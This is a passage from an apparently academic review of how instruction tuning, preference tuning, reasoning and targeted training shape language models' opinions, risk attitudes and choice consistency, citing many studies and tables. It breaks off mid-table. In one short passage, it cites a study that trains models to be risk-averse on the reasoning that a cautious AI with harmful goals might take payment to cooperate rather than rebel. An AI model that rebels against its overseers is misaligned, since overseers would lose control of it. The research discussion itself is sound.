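Instruction data seem to influence models' opinions much more than their biases. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two instruction datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or was neutral.

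The models quickly shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of examples generated by a language model, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's share of supportive answers by 15 points and barely raised its share of neutral ones.

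This doesn't contradict the cross-tuning result. A model can copy a neutral answer about immigration from similar examples, but a bias is a difference between answers to two versions of a question, and the examples seldom show both versions together. This kind of training can still make a model look more consistent without improving its judgment, because if it learns to be neutral about everything, its answers to related questions will agree.

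Preference tuning usually changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues continued training on two popular sets of preferred and rejected answers, using three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO); SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO; and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They describe the changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no share moved by more than 13 points. But on climate change, SimPO raised the share of supportive answers by 27 points and PPO by 20, a larger change than Alpaca had produced on immigration.

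The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and seldom in opinion, so training on them does little to change a model's views. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised the small Llama's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. When they reduced the penalty, the model's opinions moved further.

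The kind of contrast between paired answers also seems to matter in full-scale training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each training stage and found that a preference for harmless options appeared suddenly at DPO, after instruction tuning had made no difference. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 also went through DPO but never developed this preference. Its DPO data paired answers from strong and weak reasoners, whereas the Instruct model's data paired better and worse replies to users.

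The effects of even strong training pressure may not carry over to new questions. Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers, and the models exaggerated the majority's views on questions they had seen. But Qwen3 8B understated the majority's views on questions it hadn't seen, by 4.5 to 17.7 percentage points depending on how the researchers grouped people. The model seems to have learned particular answers more than a general outlook. If training for consistent choices works the same way, a model could choose consistently among familiar options in a test but inconsistently among new ones.

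Experiments that stop after instruction tuning may also miss part of the effect of later training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested the public versions of Olmo 3 7B and found that much of the bias was already present after pretraining and instruction tuning. But the total share of bias rose from 35.8% after instruction tuning to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

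## Paired reasoning and conversational models

The cross-tuning experiment stopped at instruction tuning, so it couldn't show what reasoning training adds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning models with conversational ones on choices between gambles. The reasoning models came much closer to maximising expected payoff, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. But reasoning models also write out working before they answer, and experiments that switch this working off suggest it accounts for much of the difference.

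### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues tested seven frontier models, seven smaller open-weight models and six partly trained versions of Olmo 3. They also recruited 360 people in the United States. Every model and person chose between the same three pairs of gambles, presented once as possible winnings and once as possible losses.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Average amounts | Benchmark's choice, winnings | Benchmark's choice, losses |
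|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | A sure 3,500 | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

Some questions stated the odds, while others instead listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from each gamble. Each question appeared in both orders and with three instructions: to give only a choice, to add one sentence of explanation, or to add a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times each.

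The benchmark is an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher average payoff or the lower average loss. Ge and colleagues measured how often each model chose a given gamble under each condition and correlated these rates with the benchmark's choices.

A consistent but cautious chooser would do badly on this measure. Suppose its utility from gaining x is

u(x) = −e^(−x/10)

where x is negative for a loss. This function always gives more money a higher utility, but extra winnings matter less and less, and extra losses matter more and more. In the third pair of losses, gamble A has the lower average loss, but its expected utility is −1.101 and gamble B's is −1.098, so the cautious chooser takes B. In fact, it takes B in all six questions. It satisfies every axiom of expected utility, yet it agrees with the benchmark only three times out of six, no better than tossing a coin.

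This kind of caution is common in language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about accepting contracts roughly maximised expected utility, given their own estimates of success, but every model was risk-averse. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) avoids assuming that a model should be neutral about risk by fitting many kinds of utility function to its choices.

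Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency between winnings and losses has a similar flaw. It gives a perfect score to a model that takes the opposite gamble when winnings become losses, so a model that chooses cautiously in both cases scores zero. A test of framing invariance must describe the same outcomes in two ways, but winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes. The experiment also can't detect preference cycles, because no gamble appears in more than one pair.

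### Two groups of models

The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the benchmark. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all had correlations below 0.5. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the benchmark, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The conversational models didn't choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

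Order effects are better evidence about consistency, because no attitude to risk can justify choosing a gamble only when it comes first. The reasoning models made nearly the same choices in both orders, while the conversational models often changed theirs.

Replacing the stated odds with lists of payoffs moved every model away from the benchmark. The change was moderate for the frontier reasoning models but large for the conversational models and most of the open reasoning models. A model has to count or add up the payoffs in a list, so bad arithmetic could make its choices erratic even if its attitude to risk were stable.

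### Decisiveness in matched pairs

The smaller open-weight models allow closer comparisons, because three of the reasoning models have a conversational counterpart of the same size and generation. For each model, Ge and colleagues fitted the formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

where V is a gamble's value after allowing for the model's attitude to risk and any distortion of the odds, and β is decisiveness. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a model with a β of 50 takes it 62% of the time, and a model with a β of 1,000 takes it almost every time. The fit allowed values from 0.01 to 1,000. In the table, the first figure in each cell is β for winnings and the second is β for losses.

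| Pair | Conversational, stated odds | Reasoning, stated odds | Conversational, lists | Reasoning, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 / 0.01 | 1,000 / 403 | 0.01 / 2.45 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 / 0.01 | 726 / 1,000 | 17 / 2.84 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 / 121 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 4.80 / 1.29 | 1,000 / 466 |

With stated odds, the reasoning model in every pair is far more decisive than the conversational one. With lists, this is true only of the Qwen3 and Olmo pairs. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B is barely more decisive than its counterpart about winnings and less decisive about losses.

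A model can have a low β without answering at random. The formula ignores the order of the options, so a model that always picks the gamble listed first would get a β near zero. When Ge and colleagues measured decisiveness directly, by how one-sided each model's answers were when they repeated an identical question, all the models were fairly decisive. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from the conversational models' sensitivity to order.

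The fitted attitudes to risk are less reliable. GPT-5.1's best-fitting curve implies mild caution about winnings, but the 95% confidence interval for that parameter contains only risk-seeking values, so it excludes the estimate itself. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine attitudes to risk.

Larger open models also tended to be closer to both the benchmark and people, and lists of payoffs disrupted models with 30 or 32 billion parameters less than those with 7 billion. However, the larger Qwen models belong to a newer generation, so they differ from the smaller ones in more than size. The cleanest comparison is between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, but both had already reached the maximum β with stated odds.

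### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

Olmo 3's developers released a copy of each model after every training stage, so Ge and colleagues could look for the point where its choices changed. The figures are again β for winnings and losses.

| Model | Latest stage | Stated odds | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | Supervised examples | 309 / 130 | 1.41 / 0.01 |
| 7B Instruct | Preference tuning | 320 / 142 | 2.86 / 0.07 |
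| 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| 7B Think | Supervised examples | 1,000 / 509 | 21.7 / 10.6 |
| 7B Think | Preference tuning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| 7B Think | Reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |
| 32B Think | Supervised examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 418 / 355 |
| 32B Think | Preference tuning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 563 |
| 32B Think | Reinforcement learning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 235 |

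Ge and colleagues found that neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had a systematic effect. They suggest that the difference between reasoning and conversational models comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining.

With stated odds, the Think models were already at or near the maximum, so the later stages had little chance to show an effect. With lists, preference tuning coincided with a rise in the 7B Think model's figures, from about 22 to 1,000 for winnings and from about 11 to 824 for the other measure. The 95% interval for the earlier winnings figure is 16.5 to 30.5, so random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain the change. The larger model also became more decisive at this stage, though it had started much higher. Its higher starting point may be an effect of size, but the comparison involves only one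 pair of models.

Preference tuning may have helped by making the 7B model better at arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues report that it raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 69.6 to 74.6. It also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the gain wasn't only in reliability. The contrast between strong and weak reasoners in the training pairs mattered, because training Olmo only to imitate the strong model's answers made it worse.

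The limit on answer length might also have affected the results. Ge and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per answer and discarded any answer without a valid choice, but Olmo 3 Think was trained to write up to 32,000 tokens. If a training stage changed the length of the model's reasoning, it would also have changed which answers were discarded.

A bigger problem with crediting the supervised examples is that both models have learned from examples of reasoning. Olmo 3 Instruct starts its own supervised stage from the copy of Olmo 3 Think that has already trained on those examples, rather than from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues found that this head start raised an early Instruct model's score on a mathematics test from 60.3 to 65.9. They also found "no remnants of thinking traces" in its answers, so the model had kept some of the skill but stopped writing out its working.

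The drop in decisiveness therefore came after training on a second set of examples, which showed the model how to answer directly. The model may have become less decisive because it stopped writing out its reasoning, but the new examples could also have affected its choices in other ways. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the same training stage restored a median of 40% of the variety in answers that the reasoning examples had removed, so conversational examples can evidently undo some of the effects of earlier training.

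### Switching the working off

The most direct way to separate the effects of training from those of thinking time is to test the same model with and without reasoning. Tak and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off, and scored them on the four axioms of expected utility. To satisfy completeness, for example, a model had to make the same choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow whichever option was listed first. To satisfy continuity, it could switch only once between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10 as the chance of the $30 rose from 0% to 100%.

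Models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their working. The Qwen3 model also needed written working to switch sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Without it, many models took the gamble about equally often whether it was a good bet or a bad one. The weights were identical in both modes, so training alone can't explain the difference. Some of the difference still comes from skill at calculation, because the models were instructed to maximise their money in the tests of continuity and independence.

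Reasoning didn't help on every task. When Tak and colleagues offered models a smaller sum now or a larger one later, several, including Olmo 3 Think, required extra money that bore no sensible relation to the length of the delay. Models can use the expected value formula to evaluate gambles, but it doesn't determine how much extra money should make up for a month's wait.

Using a different kind of test, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no benefit from thinking. He gave seven models 30 business decisions designed to reveal six biases, including anchoring and framing. Each decision had two versions that were supposed to differ only in an irrelevant detail, and he measured bias as the shift in a model's average answer between them, as a share of the scale. For GPT-5.1, the average size of the shift was 0.243 with thinking off and 0.299 with it on, a difference that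 could be due to chance. Across all four model families, reasoning was associated with a shift 0.031 larger (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). More thinking didn't reliably reduce the shift in any model.

Kraishan's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models reasoned only briefly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when he allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 at every setting. The study also included only five decisions per bias. The loss-aversion scores were strongly negative, which Kraishan says is what a risk-neutral maximiser of expected value would produce. A model that calculated more carefully could therefore look more biased on those items.

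Even so, his results fit the idea that thinking helps mainly when there is something to calculate. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) also found a weakness in judgment that thinking didn't fix. Four models trusted sources with spurious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off.

Karouzos and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Olmo 3 Think, which has no switch for turning reasoning off, by inserting an empty block in place of its reasoning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school mathematics and 32% on geometry, but the answers remained just as similar to one another in meaning. Training on supervised examples had already removed 62% of the base model's variety. Preference tuning removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning restored 4%.

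These results suggest that training makes answers uniform and working makes them correct, but they can't show whether a model's choices would stay the same, because the similarity measure compares whole passages of text. Two answers that differ only in the final number look almost identical, and a model could give very similar explanations for choosing A and for choosing B. In a separate test of logical agreement on mathematics, the final answers agreed less when the model did not write out its working.

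Turning off a model's reasoning may also fail to remove all of it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) trained three models from the same base, one on examples with reasoning, one on examples without it, and one on both. With reasoning turned off, the model trained on both still wrote much longer answers than the model trained only on examples without reasoning, and got more of them right. Comparing a single model with reasoning on and off may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning contributes.

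Ge and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices, but the results don't settle the matter either. Asking for a one-sentence explanation usually moved the conversational models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them back. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose before explaining, and any calculation would then come too late to improve the choice.

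### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve new problems or makes correct answers more frequent on problems it already solves occasionally. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

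Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more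 efficient without giving them new ways of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that base models may reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. It found that the trained models beat the base models at every number of attempts when only attempts with correct reasoning counted. But lucky guesses don't seem to explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. Yue's team read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

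The answer may depend on the training method. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains over 128 attempts only when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model. A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addressed this by giving the model a little guidance from a teacher on such problems, which improved its results over 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The new reasoning therefore came partly from the teacher's examples, not only from rewards.

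Some of the apparent gain comes from finishing before the token limit rather than from better reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a single score combines finishing in time with solving the problem. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. The same caution applies to Ge and colleagues' experiment, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens.

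These studies use problems with correct answers, but the dispute also matters for choices. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's usual answers more frequent, its choices will form fewer cycles even though its ranking of the options stays the same.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's usual answer without adding any ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after this training. The base model's most likely response to each was wrong, but it answered correctly in about 24% of random attempts and solved each problem at least once in 64 tries. A model that correctly compares two gambles' expected values one time in four could similarly learn to do so nearly every time. Its usual choices would change and all follow one formula, even though it already knew the method before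 training.

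## Training models directly to be consistent

In the experiments described so far, any gain in consistency was a by-product of training for something else. Several groups have instead trained models directly to be consistent. This training works well on familiar kinds of question and less reliably on new ones. Most of it has models imitate consistent answers, unlike Chu and Chu's money pump, in which participants lost money when they contradicted themselves.

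### Acting on stated beliefs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, studied two ways a model can contradict itself. It can change its estimate of a probability when only the stakes have changed, or choose an action that doesn't fit its own estimate.

They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets. One describes a student who has passed none of nine courses and asks whether the university should offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, the expected cost is 100(1 − p) with support and 1,000p without it. These are equal when p is 100/1,100, or about 9%, so a model that estimates a higher risk should choose support.

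Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning actions or costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same case with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and eight wordings, which presented the decision as, for example, buying insurance or placing a bet.

The six models were small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters. All were already instruction-tuned. When they answered directly, mentioning the costs shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

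For the extra training, Yamin and colleagues combined each model's original estimate and the action it implied into a short answer. They never used the real outcome, such as whether the student dropped out. After training on these answers, the shift in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 points, and every model made fewer contradictory decisions in every condition.

The researchers tailored the target answers to each model's own beliefs, but this is still training pressure and not feedback, because the models imitated answers the researchers had put together and nothing scored the models' own decisions.

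The two improvements carried over differently to new subjects and new wordings. In subjects left out of training, decisions fitted beliefs almost as well as in familiar ones, but the costs distorted beliefs two to three times as much. With new wordings, beliefs stayed almost as steady, but decisions contradicted them more often. When training had included no wording of the same general type, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the model's own estimate.

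A model that answered "50%" to every question and acted accordingly would get a perfect score on both measures. The questions also state the costs, so they test whether a model minimises a given expected cost, not whether it has a stable ranking of its own.

### Short answers and worked reasoning

Yamin and colleagues also trained versions of the models on examples of the model's own reasoning about the probability, followed by a calculation of the costs. The benefit depended on model size. When asked to reason without extra training, the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, and training cut this rate several-fold. The largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models started at only 5% to 8%, and training brought them below 2%, but only on familiar wordings.

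On new types of wording, three models did worse after this training than when the researchers had only asked them to reason. They may have learned a calculation too closely tied to the formats they had practised. Worked reasoning still produced better decisions than short answers in nearly all comparisons. But it was not generally better at keeping beliefs steady, as short answers worked better for Qwen and worked reasoning tended to work better for Gemma.

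Training on short answers was better than training on worked reasoning for teaching models to notice when they lacked the information to decide. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half the questions. Before training, models that answered directly correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training on short answers raised their accuracy to between 85% and 99.7%, compared with 59% to 93% for training on worked reasoning. But when both costs were present, the models trained on short answers for this task still contradicted themselves in 12% to 27% of decisions. The best results usually came from using one model to check for missing costs and another to decide.

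### Removing cycles from preferences

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tried to reduce preference cycles. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on people's judgments of which of two summaries was better, with 10% of the judgments reversed at random to imitate careless answers. For a second, cleaned version of the data, they ranked the summaries by wins and losses and generated new comparisons that all agreed with the ranking. A third version also included reversed questions, such as which summary was worse.

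| Training data | Groups of five with no cycle | Same choice in both orders | Opposite choice when question reversed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy judgments | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Cleaned judgments | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Cleaned, with reversed questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Training on the noisy judgments, contradictions included, produced about three-quarters of the reduction in cycles. The cleaned data also contained twice as many comparisons, so removing contradictions may not explain the remaining quarter. Learning to judge summaries seems to have made the model more consistent about them.

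The model handled reversed questions better only when it had trained on them. It seems to have learned a separate habit for each test rather than a general rule against contradicting itself. As in the experiment on beliefs, it learned by imitation, and nobody scored its own choices during training.

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering usually made cycles more common in models without extra training. For Llama 3 8B, it lowered the share of groups with no cycle from 91% to 65% on another set of summaries. The researchers suspect that the models applied slightly different standards in each comparison. Reasoning may have helped in the other experiment because a cost calculation uses the same formula every time.

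### Teaching a chosen utility function

A model can also become consistent by learning a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used direct preference optimization to teach models several utility functions, then gave them a questionnaire about everyday risks. Training on the most risk-seeking function made a model much more willing to take financial risks, but the trained models differed less in their attitudes to health, social and ethical risks.

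Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach a broader disposition. They want AI systems to be cautious about resources because a cautious system with harmful goals might accept payment to cooperate instead of gambling on rebellion. They wrote descriptions of a character with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. This character values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38.

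During training, each model wrote responses to open-ended dilemmas. A second copy of the model, with the character description in its prompt, then computed the probability it would have given each token in those responses, and training moved the first copy's probabilities toward the second's. The feedback therefore applied to the model's own output. However, it was based on comparing each response with the described character, not with the model's other choices, so it didn't penalise contradictions directly.

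The training dilemmas included no menus with numerical odds. Dhoot and colleagues tested the models on such menus and on less familiar formats, including decisions made through a software tool and budgets to divide freely. In the less familiar formats, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained on example answers to menus made it 46% to 57% of the time. But with two Gemma models, the example answers worked as well or better. The Qwen comparison also favors character training because it uses the best of 12 descriptions for each model.

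The training had side effects. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, and the largest Gemma was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution.

### Rewards for correct economics

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. They first trained it to imitate 868 correct worked solutions from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems about topics such as game theory and biases in choice, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers.

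The researchers tested the model on 300 new problems and on games it hadn't trained on. In ten of the games, it played against itself 20 times, and they counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. In ten others, it played against a fixed opponent such as GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics problems correct | 48.3% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
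| Equilibrium, simultaneous moves | 39% | 47% | 51% |
| Equilibrium, moves in turn | 79% | 78% | 86% |
| Wins against a fixed opponent | 49% | 53% | 56% |

Imitation produced most of the gain on the economics problems. Reinforcement learning added only seven correct answers, from 179 to 186. (The paper gives the second figure as 63%, but 186 out of 300 is 62%.) A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

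The gain in equilibrium play is more convincing but uneven. Two of the ten games account for about three-quarters of the overall improvement, and in two others the model reached equilibrium less often after training. Although the games were new, the training problems had already covered the relevant theory, including dominated strategies and equilibria.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reward gave the model a general tendency to look for equilibria. A comparison model trained on other kinds of reasoning problems would show whether the economics mattered, but they didn't train one. The reward also didn't depend on comparing one choice with another, so if the model became more consistent, it did so because correct answers to problems about rational choice tend to agree with each other.

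Some other evidence supports this indirect route. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurate forecasts, and its forecasts also contradicted each other less after training.

### Penalties without correct answers

Andrews proposes penalising a model directly for contradictory choices. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate how far they are from satisfying an axiom. The developer wouldn't need to know the right answer to any problem. Andrews describes three penalties but hasn't trained a model with them.

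One penalty for inconsistency applies to probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. At those probabilities, 60 cents is a fair price for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns exactly $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of bets. Here the loss is 20 cents on two $1 bets, so the penalty is 0.1.

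The penalty for purchases is 1 minus the CCEI, so a CCEI of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.2. The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together, and it can detect contradictions that GARP misses. Suppose a model can buy two kinds of claim, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it stays dry.

| Budget | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
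|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

These purchases pass GARP, because the first budget was too small to buy the second basket. But if extra money is worth less the more one has, buying more rain claims at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single set of beliefs fits both purchases.

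Andrews measures the contradiction by multiplying the larger payoff in each comparison by the same fraction and lowering that fraction until the contradiction disappears. The 14 dry claims stop outweighing the 12 rain claims when the fraction reaches 12/14, or about 0.86, so the penalty is about 0.14.

Of all the training signals here, these penalties most resemble a money pump, because they depend on contradictions between the model's own choices. They also share its weakness that a model could escape them by following a simple rule. For example, a model could avoid the purchase penalty by always dividing its budget equally between goods. Andrews stresses that coherent choices can serve terrible goals and that developers would still need other training signals.

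In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) raise three practical objections to the penalty. It might interfere with training in unexpected ways, developers would have to decide how much weight to give it, and CCEI scores depend heavily on the design of the test. They instead fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts numerical series, on data from 50,000 simulated buyers. To simulate the buyers, they drew purchases at random and kept only those that didn't violate GARP.

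The tuned model was given 35 real choices by each of 154 people and predicted their later ones. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17% to 18% lower over the next five to fifteen. Only 20 of the 154 people passed GARP, so the improvement extended to people whose own choices weren't consistent.

This is an example of training pressure, but the test measured how well the model predicted other people's choices, not how consistently it made its own. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to GARP, because every simulated buyer spent exactly 100 and the model could have improved just by learning that purchases must add up to the budget. Training a version on buyers who spent their whole budget but violated GARP would separate the two explanations, but Aguiar and Kashaev didn't report one.

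### Models that trade and see their results

Market experiments give models feedback on their own decisions through the prompt, without changing their weights. In Ouyang and Sui (2026), *Dissecting AI Trading*, groups of 20 or 24 models traded shares of one stock for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. They saw past prices and their own trades, and kept notes on their mistakes. Each share paid an average of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share's fundamental value was 0.7/0.05, or 14.

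On average, prices rose above 14 and later fell back. Traders expected recent price rises to continue. They also seemed to show the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winners too early and hold losers too long. But Ouyang and Sui valued each trader's initial shares at 14, so for a trader who had bought no more, a "gain" meant only that the price was above 14, when selling is sensible. Ouyang and Sui adjusted for the traders' price forecasts, but this only partly solves the problem. Their estimates also don't show whether the tendency weakened with experience.

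Llama 3.1 70B produced some of the largest bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost perfectly. The two are the same size, so size can't explain the difference.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran longer markets, in which six models forecast a price for 50 rounds and saw their earnings after each one. The price depended on the average forecast:

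price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price would be 60 if all the models forecast the fundamental value of 60, and about 98 if they all forecast 100. Earnings depended only on how close a forecast was to the actual price, up to 1,300 per round, so models that all kept forecasting 100 would each earn about 1,204 per round and lose little from their shared mistake.

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, and three stayed at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but at least 79% of their traders made systematically biased forecasts. Reasoning sometimes made results worse, although it appeared to help in Ge and colleagues' gambles. Qwen3 14B formed bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off.

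Experience didn't reliably prevent bubbles either. In markets that mixed six different models, 12% of runs were fairly calm for 25 rounds and then formed a bubble.

Some models did learn from their results. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini forecast prices of about 60 among copies of themselves, but each began to follow the trend when Saxena and colleagues placed it among five Qwen3 14B traders. Gemini earned an average of 536 per round, more than the Qwen traders' 388, but it made prices more volatile. Following the trend was a reasonable response to the other traders and had little to do with making a model's own preferences more consistent.

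List's trading experiment would be hard to repeat with models, because those Tak and colleagues tested showed the opposite of the endowment effect. Preference reversals would be a better target. Chadwick and colleagues, cited by Andrews, build money pumps against models, but they correct the contradictory answers afterwards and don't train the models on their losses. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training a model on such losses makes it more consistent.

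### A sufficient cause and the actual cause

Training a model to be consistent shows that such training is enough to produce consistency. It doesn't show that ordinary models became consistent through similar training, just as a student learning French from lessons doesn't show that people in France learned it that way.

In the experiment on beliefs, the smaller models often contradicted their own beliefs until they had extra training, whereas some larger ones seldom did when asked to reason, even without that training. Someone who saw only the finished models couldn't tell which ones had needed the extra training. The larger models had still been through ordinary instruction tuning, so their consistency can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

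Targeted training could explain the consistency of ordinary models only if their usual training contained something similar. Developers don't normally train models with penalties based on GARP or with target answers built from a model's own beliefs. Preference data is a more plausible candidate. Before Liu and colleagues added noise to their human judgments, 98.4% of groups of five summaries contained no cycle, so the examples in such data are mostly consistent. But their experiment tested the model on the same kind of judgment it was trained on, so it doesn't show that learning to compare summaries would make a model's choices between gambles or world events more consistent.

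The training experiments weaken one argument that capability explains consistency. If small models were inconsistent simply because they were too small, brief further training shouldn't have helped them as much as it did. They evidently had the capacity to choose more consistently on these tasks. However, the worked examples also taught them how to compare expected costs, so part of the improvement was a gain in skill.

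## An experiment that could separate the causes

None of the experiments described so far varied capability, training pressure and feedback separately. A better experiment is now possible because some developers publish copies of their models saved throughout training. A researcher could take base models of different sizes from one family, train each in several ways, and see which changes make the models' choices more consistent.

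### What each cause predicts

The table shows what should happen if only one of the causes were at work.

| Comparison | Capability | Training pressure | Feedback |
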